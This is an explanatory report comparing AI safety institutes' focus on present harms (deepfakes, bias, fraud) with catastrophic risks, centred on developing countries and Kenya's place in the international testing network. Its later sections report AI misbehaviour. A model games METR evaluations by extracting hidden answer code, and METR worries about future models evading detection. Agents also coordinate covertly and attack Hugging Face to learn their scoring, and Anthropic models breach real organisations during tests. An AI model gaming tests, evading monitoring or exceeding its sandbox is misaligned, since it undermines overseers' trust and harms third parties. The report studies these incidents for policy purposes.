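# Present harms or catastrophic risks: what developing countries test AI systems for

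## Government AI testing and the international network

An AI safety institute is a public body, or a body with a government mandate, that tests AI systems for the harm they could do. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Official names differ and sometimes change. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

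All these bodies list more harms than they have staff to test for, and the shortage is worst at small institutes. An institute with a dozen staff might be in a country where fraudsters use cloned voices in phone calls, faked videos of candidates circulate before elections, and a lending app rejects applicants from poorer districts. Its staff also read that the newest models might help someone make a biological weapon. The institute would need speakers of local languages to test for the first three harms and microbiologists to test for the last, and it would struggle to hire both.

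Larger institutes have not agreed on what evaluators with limited money, staff and time should prioritise. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) records that members of the institutes' international network left this question open when they met in December 2025. France's institute has since proposed a procedure, which Britain's AI Security Institute summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform, who makes that decision and which results would change it. They then start with a light test and go deeper only if it turns up a signal. An institute could use this procedure to rule out tests that would not affect any decision, but it would still have to decide for itself whether deepfakes are a higher priority than pathogens.

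### Harms, models and deployments

Present harms are harms that AI already causes, here mainly deepfakes (fabricated audio, images or video of real people), bias, fraud and local misinformation. For example, a caller uses a cloned voice to persuade a mother that her son needs money. Catastrophic risks are possible large-scale harms from the most capable models, here mainly serious cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and help with biological weapons. For example, a model might guide a person without laboratory training through producing a dangerous virus.

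*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 policy article in the journal *Science*, similarly divides harms by the state of the evidence. It lists scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, bias and privacy violations among the harms already happening. There was only partial evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and experts made very different predictions about them. The entry on hacking is now out of date, because OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026 (Rudra Chaudhuri, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Harms can therefore move from one group to the other, but serious cyberattacks stay under catastrophic risks here because of the scale they could reach.

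A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic's Mythos, to which the company restricts access, is a 2026 example. Many officials use "AI safety" to cover only frontier models. Others include weaker systems but disagree about whether bias is a safety issue. CSIS uses the narrow sense but still counts deepfakes, along with bioterrorism, among the risks of advanced AI. An institute that tests only frontier models can therefore test for deepfakes, but it would miss the older, cheaper tools that a local fraudster may be using.

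Model risk also differs from deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model can do, whoever has it, as with the virus guide. Deployment risk depends on how an institution uses a system, and on whom. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) illustrates the difference. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. The same model in a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and if it can act on its own, it may pay out the wrong refund. Testing the model alone would probably miss the refund errors, which depend on the company's documents, filters and tools.

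Present harms often depend on how a model is deployed, as biased lending depends on the lender, while catastrophic risks such as help with pathogens often depend on the model itself. But people are already losing money to voice cloning, which is a model capability. Catastrophic risk can also depend on deployment, since an autonomous agent becomes far more dangerous once an electricity company lets it operate the grid.

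### How a government test runs

Testing has five steps: choose a harm, build tasks, run the model or system, score the results, and report them to someone who can act. Most of the technical advice below comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the network, now called NAAIMES, wrote for outside testers. The running example, a chatbot that might mislead Kenyan voters, is invented.

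"Misinformation" is too broad to measure, so the staff begin with a working definition. They might ask how often the chatbot gives the wrong polling date, polling place or eligibility rule when someone asks in Swahili or English. They also write down what this definition leaves out, such as faked videos.

Then the staff need tasks, in this case a few hundred voters' questions with correct answers from the electoral commission. Testers can often borrow a public set of questions, and Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages for running tests, come with many installed. But the answers to a public set may have been in a model's training data, or the best models may all score so high that the questions no longer show which is better. For a Kenyan election the staff will probably have to write their own questions, which costs more but ensures that they weren't in any model's training data.

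Testers put each question to the chatbot several times, because its answers vary, and keep a full log of inputs and outputs. A team that wants to find the most a model can do will rework its prompts and settings to get the best performance, a practice known as capability elicitation. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the items and keeping the rest unseen for the final score, since tuning and reporting on the same items will overstate the model's performance. The election team should use questions as people really type them, because voters do not tune prompts. A team measuring a dangerous capability may also want to turn off safeguards, the measures that developers add to stop a model from giving harmful answers, but the election team needs them on because voters will use the chatbot that way.

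For deployed systems, Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system as an ordinary user would, with the same tools, filters and memory in place. The test material should also resemble the real work. Software that drafts medical notes, for example, should be tested with summaries of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions. Such testing requires cooperation from the company or ministry that operates the system, which may have confidential data to protect.

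Testers can score multiple-choice questions with an answer key, but free-text replies have to be read. A test can produce tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so testers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers or actions against written criteria. Judge models can be inconsistent from run to run and may have the same biases as the model under test, so NAAIMES tells testers to have people mark a representative sample and compare the two sets of marks. This check is important in the Kenyan example because a judge model with poor Swahili could make the results badly wrong while the averages still looked normal.

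Testing for some harms requires human subjects, unlike the automated tests just described. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the system with people who have only ordinary means, such as an internet search.

The last step is reporting the findings. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, and the network's members agree that non-specialists should be able to follow the main findings. Who can act on them depends on the harm. Kenya's electoral commission could warn voters about a bad chatbot within a day. If testing shows that a foreign company's model gives real help with pathogens, the company can fix the model or withhold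 it, but a small country's government can do little beyond passing the result on.

### The network

Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, launched the network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, listed things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing resources and developing tests together, but set no specific goals. According to CSIS, Italy and Germany, which had signed the statement, were potential members at that point. In September Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that the final place would go to Kenya instead.

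The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, chaired by the US institute. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four priority areas.

- **Research:** advancing the study of the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and sharing the results.
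- **Testing:** building common practices, possibly through joint testing exercises, which several members design, run or analyse together.
- **Guidance:** finding shared ways to interpret the results of tests.
- **Inclusion:** engaging countries "at all levels of development" by sharing information and technical tools.

The members attached "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to all four. They named no particular harm and no procedure for choosing one. The paragraph on inclusion provides for the network to share tools and information with others, in the hope that more people can take part in the science. The provision is well-meant, but it gives developing countries no say over what the tools measure.

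The first agenda was more specific and went beyond catastrophic risks. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), a fact sheet from the US standards agency that housed the American institute, lists synthetic content as the first of three topics, ahead of foundation model testing and risk assessment. The harms listed under synthetic content included sexual imagery made without consent, fraud and impersonation. Funders pledged more than $11 million for research on the topic. No developing country's government was among them; they were the US, Australian and South Korean governments, two philanthropies, and a fund run jointly by AI developers and philanthropies.

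In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. Ministers attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The new name omits "Safety", and the network's stated purpose became to measure and evaluate the capabilities of advanced AI, which relate mainly to model risk. But the members also agreed in San Diego that tests should account for languages and cultures and that deployed systems need testing as well as models, though they had not settled how to test deployed systems.

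The AI Security Institute listed the same ten members in July 2026, and membership does not appear to have changed by early October. Kenya is the only African member. India is not on the list, and *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reported that the country's own institute had still not been formally constituted as of 7 October 2026.

Kenya is also the only developing country in the network, if "developing" means any country below the World Bank's high-income group. There is no agreed definition, but this one is easy to apply and includes India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. It excludes Singapore and South Korea, which the International Monetary Fund also classes as advanced economies. Counting Singapore as developing would be misleading, although one could argue for it because Singapore still belongs to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the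 United Nations. Singapore's institute led the network's first joint testing exercise with the American and British institutes, so developing countries would seem to have helped steer the network from the start.

### Two hypotheses about membership

Membership in the network might draw developing countries toward other members' priorities, and developing countries' agendas might change what the network tests. Both or neither of these hypotheses could be true.

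Joining the network could pull a small institute toward the network's approach to testing, because the institute receives ready-made tools and methods that are cheaper to use than inventing its own. CSIS also recommended the network to American readers partly as a way to extend US leadership and shape safety practices worldwide. From outside the network, Chaudhuri fears that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India "will inherit their answers". But he is worried about India having no working institute, and a country without one could inherit those answers without ever joining.

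To support the idea that the network pulls members towards catastrophic risks, a member would have to move staff or money from present harms to biological, cyber or autonomy risks after joining, and by more than similar countries outside the network. Without that comparison, a shift caused by the news could be mistaken for an effect of the network. India is not a member, yet Ayush quotes Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, who pointed to Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face when he called for guardrails. Budgets or minutes in which officials give the network as their reason would be better evidence than timing alone. Evidence against a pull would include a member keeping the same proportion of its testing on deepfakes and fraud for years.

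A developing country's influence on the network can be judged by the kind of authority it has over a joint test. Framework authority is the power to set which harms are tested, by which measures and with what scoring. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within rules that others have set. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, model access, data and money on which a test runs. A Kenyan team that translates an American set of questions into Swahili has content authority and may well improve the test, but the network is still testing for what it had already chosen. If the same team persuades the other members to add voice-clone fraud and to score it by a measure that Kenyans designed, it has changed the agenda. Synthetic content was already on the programme at the network's first meeting, so its appearance in a later exercise would not by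 itself be a sign of Kenyan influence.

With only one developing country in the network, nobody can test either hypothesis statistically. Selection is also a problem, because Kenya entered through an American announcement and its government may already have shared some of the larger members' priorities. The most useful evidence therefore shows, with dates, which tests Kenyan officials had planned before September 2024, what they proposed inside the network, and which proposals the other members took up.

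## The case for testing present harms first

Liz Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) starts from the observation that a model can pass every test at a frontier institute and still do harm once someone uses it. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a think tank, and sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. She argues that harm arises from the relationships between the system, the institution that uses it and the people affected by its decisions. When a company exports a model, "even though the model didn't change, the relationships around it did". She accepts that worries about deception, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are legitimate, but objects that the institutes measure models' capabilities without examining how institutions use them.

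Her four examples are a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans, a government digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system that offers no way to appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language its developers never tested. None of these is a deepfake or a scam, so her argument supports testing for bias and language failures more directly than testing for voice cloning.

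Orembo also argues that most proposals for AI safety assume functioning courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, employers who keep records, and a press able to expose failures. Under those conditions, a journalist can find a problem in a company's transparency report and a regulator can order a change. Institutions there "convert disclosure into consequences". Where institutions are weak, the same report can have no effect. Orembo gives no example of a rule that failed after a country copied it, so this mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated. It also raises a problem for her own proposal, because a test result is a disclosure too, and somebody has to act on it.

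Her argument shows that frontier tests are not enough, but not that present harms should come first, since a chatbot could equally pass every local test for bias and misinformation while the model underneath it helped someone grow a virus. People who would test for present harms first also argue that these harms are happening now, that nobody else will test for them, and that the affected countries should decide what counts as a safety problem. They often make these claims together, but any one of them could be right while the others are wrong.

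### The harms are happening now

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), written by 25 researchers and practitioners, compiles a long list of cases. It sorts Africa's risks into malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole, the same categories as in the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review by a large group of experts.

Reported malicious uses include deepfakes that Ghanaian fraudsters use to pose as a victim's relatives in mobile money scams. Altered audio clips and bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation after an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election. Among the malfunctions, Meta's content moderation software wrongly flagged posts 77 per cent of the time in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020 and failed to flag hate speech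 during Ethiopia's Tigray war. Testing a model would reveal little about the effects on society, which include lost call-centre jobs, water shortages and electronic waste.

The evidence is uneven. Segun and colleagues cite 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last three months of 2024, but they do not say how many involved AI. Their example of manipulated public opinion is attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2020, years before ChatGPT. Still, the scams, election material and moderation failures have already happened, so taking them seriously does not require accepting a forecast.

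Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, argued at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, that people who talk about safe AI think of catastrophes first, although "the most widely distributed harm is already here". He meant faked scenes from conflict zones, sexual deepfakes of women and girls, and the ease with which anyone can now dismiss a real recording as AI. The quotation comes from the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a speech-recognition transcript of the session on safety that the UN does not treat as an official record.

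Urgency is a stronger reason to act than to test. If a mother has already lost money to a scam that used a cloned voice, a government does not need a benchmark to learn that such voices can fool people. Testing is worthwhile when it reveals what victims cannot report, such as which tools fail, how often and for whom. WITNESS tested deepfake detection in this way, using its own benchmark. Gregory said that detection works least well for the people most at risk, particularly in the "global majority", roughly the developing world.

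A harm that already has victims is not necessarily the largest one. A small chance of an engineered pandemic could outweigh a great many emptied mobile money accounts. Segun and colleagues do not try to settle this comparison. Their list includes militarisation and loss of control, where they worry about extremist groups hijacking AI-enabled weapons, and they want an African institute to evaluate frontier models as well as local ones. Their paper is better evidence for widening the agenda than for putting present harms first.

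### Nobody else will test for them

Someone who thinks pathogens are the greater danger could still accept this argument. If the British institute finds that a model helps with weapons and the developer fixes the model everywhere, Kenyans benefit for free. But a Kenyan clinic cannot learn from a British weapons test whether the same model can translate a prescription into Dholuo. According to Orembo, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported machine translations that replaced "antibiotics" with "insecticides", and frontier evaluations seldom include the languages in which such failures occur.

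Unequal access to new models makes the problem worse. The large institutes get access through voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models, and Orembo points out that countries without such agreements depend on evidence from elsewhere about the systems they import. Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired the Geneva session, traced the imbalance to computing power. She said the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15 per cent. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said, because the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks testers measure and in which languages.

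African governments had done little to fill the gap by November 2023, when researchers for the Global Index on Responsible AI stopped collecting the data that Segun and colleagues use. The researchers looked for any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 41 African countries, whether by the government or by anyone else, and found some in 11. The count is old, but the standard was low, since a government plan that mentioned the subject could be enough.

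Outsiders can find harms that matter to Africans if they include the right people in their tests. In 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested facial analysis software and found an error rate of 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women. Buolamwini told the Geneva session that earlier benchmarks had given a false picture of progress because people from the global majority often made up less than 5 per cent of the data.

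The argument for testing present harms first is strongest when the harm depends on a local language or institution. Foreign institutes have little reason to study how one Kenyan lender scores market traders, and the lender has no reason to let them in. The argument is weaker for voice-cloning software, which is much the same in Nairobi and Manchester, because a large institute has reason to test it to protect its own citizens. The argument also gives large institutes no reason to change their own programmes. If anything, it depends on their continuing the frontier tests.

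### The affected countries should decide

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva. The network of testing institutes, by comparison, has ten members. In Geneva, Pakistan's delegate asked for clarity about "how safety is defined, by whom, and for whose interest". The delegate said that a small number of states and firms set the benchmarks, partly through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice, and that the result would be "standards that are exported rather than shared". Pakistan wanted countries to develop safety norms at the United Nations and to have the means to check safety assurances themselves. Its minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, had told the plenary a day earlier that inclusion means having a voice in writing the rules, according to Pakistan's Ministry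 of IT and Telecommunication (2026). Bangladesh's delegate also complained that a few countries develop standards for the many, and named bias, misinformation and deepfakes among the harms to address.

Other speakers are less clearly on this side. Orembo reports that South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect developing-country realities. The United Nations transcript does not contain that demand, but it skips near the end of the speech and may be missing some of it. In the text that remains, the speaker mostly discussed fragmented governance and overlapping rules, and asked for better coordination. Costa Rica's minister wanted every country to be able to help define the rules, but she also called for shared terms, comparable risk classifications and multilingual evaluation methods before the next Dialogue in 2027. She warned that national context must not become an excuse for systems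 whose evidence nobody can compare. None of these delegates asked the large institutes to stop testing for biological or cyber risks.

The speeches rest on an argument from self-determination. Choosing between a likely small loss and an unlikely enormous one is partly a value judgement, which no laboratory can make on a country's behalf. The people who would suffer from a wrong choice, and whose taxes pay for the institute, have the best claim to decide. This is a demand for framework authority, which a chance to translate someone else's benchmark would not satisfy. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for stronger Global South participation in AI governance discussions* reports that Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, made the same distinction when it asked for the Global South to help set priorities instead of joining consultations after others have fixed the agenda.

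I think — the argument is about who chooses, and it leaves open what they should choose.

A government with full authority might put cyberattacks first or not want an institute at all. In the 2026 statement of the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay's delegation called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for capacity-building, finance, practical partnerships and more coherence across the UN. It supported safeguards against bias but did not mention testing. The Dialogue did not settle the question either. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, include human rights and the protection of children, but none covers which harms to test for.

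A government's interests can also differ from those of the people affected. States usually run their own identity and welfare systems, so in two of Orembo's examples the government that sets the institute's priorities could be the one doing the harm. Segun and colleagues describe activists' concerns about police facial recognition cameras in Uganda, and a government that relies on such cameras is unlikely to ask its own institute to look for abuses. Unless groups outside government have a role in testing, self-determination only moves the choice of priorities from foreign officials to local ones. Orembo would make civil society groups an integral part of any testing body, because they often come across harms long before these reach official reporting systems.

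### Regulation instead of testing

Critics can fairly say that many deployment harms call for regulation or redress rather than testing, and that an institute would waste its few staff on measuring problems whose causes are already plain. For example, a welfare claimant who has lost her payments wants someone to hear her appeal, and a benchmark score won't help her. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told a parallel session in Geneva that regulation guided by human rights was "the most obvious solution", according to the United Nations transcript. A Moroccan minister at the same session doubted that anyone could measure what a manipulative algorithm does to a child's psychology.

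Orembo's examples partly support the critics. The fault in the identity programme is that citizens cannot refuse it, which is a matter for law. A welfare system could be perfectly accurate and still give people no way to appeal. Testers could do more about credit scoring by comparing the scores of informal and salaried workers with similar repayment records. Only the translation model has a fault that testing alone would expose.

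Most of the action plan that Segun and colleagues propose also doesn't involve testing. They want African governments to base AI policy on human rights, teach the public about AI and hold a yearly African Union forum on safety and security. Their other two proposals do involve testing. These are an African safety institute and an early-warning system that would detect deepfakes and disinformation as they spread. Benchmarks in more than 25 African languages would measure that system's accuracy and fairness.

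Defenders of testing can reply that regulators need evidence. One rejected applicant cannot prove that a scoring system discriminates, because proving it requires comparing thousands of decisions. Türk's own model for regulation was medicine, which goes through ten to fifteen years of trials and review before it reaches the market, so the regulation he has in mind depends on tests. A lack of laws is also not always the problem. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws, and they blame weak enforcement for leaving room for predatory lending.

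Testing can work even where courts are weak, as long as the results reach the buyer before the sale. A health ministry that learns that a translation system confuses medicines can refuse to buy it. This partly solves the problem Orembo raises of who will act on a result. Segun and colleagues note that Rwanda's AI policy already suggests guidelines for procurement. Kenya's Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox to supervise new AI applications, though Orembo says that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

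This reply does not cover every case. A ministry that wants a compulsory identity scheme will not change its mind because of a test result, and a private lender will not share its data unless a regulator can demand it. An institute that puts present harms first would do better to start with medical translation, where a bad result could stop a purchase, and to let legislators and courts decide whether people have the right to refuse a digital identity.

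## The case for testing biological, cyber and autonomy risks

A government can often correct a present harm after the first victims complain. A lender that scores market traders unfairly hurts them one at a time, and a regulator who hears about it can step in. An engineered pandemic, or a cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for weeks, could hurt millions of people before officials understood what was happening. People who want governments to test for catastrophic risks argue mainly that if officials wait for evidence from victims, it will come too late.

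The strength of the argument depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-assisted pandemic would kill ten million people. If the chance of one is one in a thousand each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, which would justify a large testing programme, but if the chance is one in a million, the toll is ten. Experts disagree widely about the real numbers, and a test that narrows the range of their estimates is worth paying for.

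### What the British and American institutes cover

Britain's institute was set up to focus on a limited set of risks. When it became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, the UK government said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ten days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", according to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) justified the focus by saying that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months.

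The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the remit. He said it was unclear whether they still had a plan to address it elsewhere. Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias through other programmes, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge that funds ways to reduce discrimination.

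A developing country should be careful about copying this arrangement. Britain could take bias out of one team's remit because other teams covered it, but a country with a single small AI body might be left with nobody working on bias. Britain's move away from present harms was also only partial, since the institute kept working on fraud and gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

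The American institute has changed more. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*), and the institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tests are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The remit also covers back doors in adversaries' systems, but it doesn't mention bias or loss of control. Staff could presumably still test for loss of control as a national security risk.

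NIST, the institute's parent agency, still does some work on bias, though it would not help a Kenyan loan applicant much. One of the six groups in its consortium of outside organisations has "bias effects" in its name, but its task is to make language models more useful for intelligence analysis, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

Both governments also have a practical reason for the choice. Testing for weapons and serious cyberattacks requires experts, who often work for the state. The British institute works with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that the American institute leads with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. A university or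 charity could build a good test of bias in lending but would have more trouble judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent was correct.

### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

The best language models now outperform experts on some written tests of biology. Growing a virus also takes manual skill, which people mostly learn through practice, so a high score does not show that a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much models help beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which they describe as the largest public randomised trial on the question.

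The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial tested how much the models helped, not how well the companies' safeguards worked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

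The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The models did seem to help with intermediate steps. The group that had them did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. At growing cells, one of the central tasks, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models lower the chance of success,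 to 2.62.

The difference between 5.2 and 6.6 per cent does not prove that language models give no help. The team had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, and the trial did not measure what a trained biologist could do with the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

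The trial's other limit is that the models it tested are now old. Most dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and several generations of models have followed. Anyone who says today that models give novices no real help with viruses is relying on evidence about models that few people still use. The trial does give a good reason to distrust claims of danger based only on written tests, and that reason will probably still hold after the percentages are out of date.

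### Cyber: a simulated attack in 32 steps

Cyber tests are easier to repeat than laboratory trials because both the attacker and the target are software. The simplest kind is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Real attacks take many such steps in a row, so Britain's AI Security Institute built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

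The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents the control systems of an industrial plant.

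The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three. A country that relied on the April report would have thought Cooling Tower was still beyond the best models. The April result was out of date within weeks, although the company had not released a model under a new name.

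The institute also tracks the longest cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and the two newest models then beat that trend too. But only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute needs harder tasks to measure such models properly.

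These simulations are easier than real attacks because the model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders and is not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, and could not say how it would do against good defences. Sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some of them point to GPT-5.5, which does about as well on a range of cyber tests. Their complaint about Anthropic's publicity may be fair, but GPT-5.5's results should not reassure anyone with a weak network, because they mean that two companies have built such a model.

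The missing defenders also matter less where real defences are weak. The simulation may be a fairly good guide to what would happen at a provincial hospital whose only computer technician has other duties, but it is a poor guide to a well-run bank in London, where staff watch for intruders at night.

### Autonomy: how long a task can a model finish?

Loss of control is harder to test for, since no institute can safely let a model run without controls to see what it does. Testers mostly measure a prerequisite, the ability to complete long tasks without help. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, an American research non-profit, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

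METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. They usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, so METR can fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. It does not measure how long an agent can keep running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time at a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

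The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The method worked well while models failed at many of the tasks. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its success rate would fall to 50 per cent only on tasks longer than any in the set, and METR has to guess how much longer. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a human eight hours or more. Since May it has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. The human timings are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

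Cheating then made the problem much worse. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it treats such attempts.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
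|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the longer trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says they did not make it change any conclusion, and warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

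Even if METR could measure a model's time horizon exactly, the result would not show whether the model can be controlled, because a capable model may behave perfectly well. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and no ordinary test before release could rule that out. Autonomy therefore has the weakest tests of the three risks, although a warning about it might matter most.

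### When tests reached real organisations

Some of these tests themselves caused harm in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while taking a cyber test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

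Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, some as far back as April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

In July, AI agents carried out autonomous cyberattacks outside simulations, which critics could previously say had never happened. These agents were taking hacking tests at the time, though, rather than doing ordinary office work. The incidents provide no evidence about biological risks.

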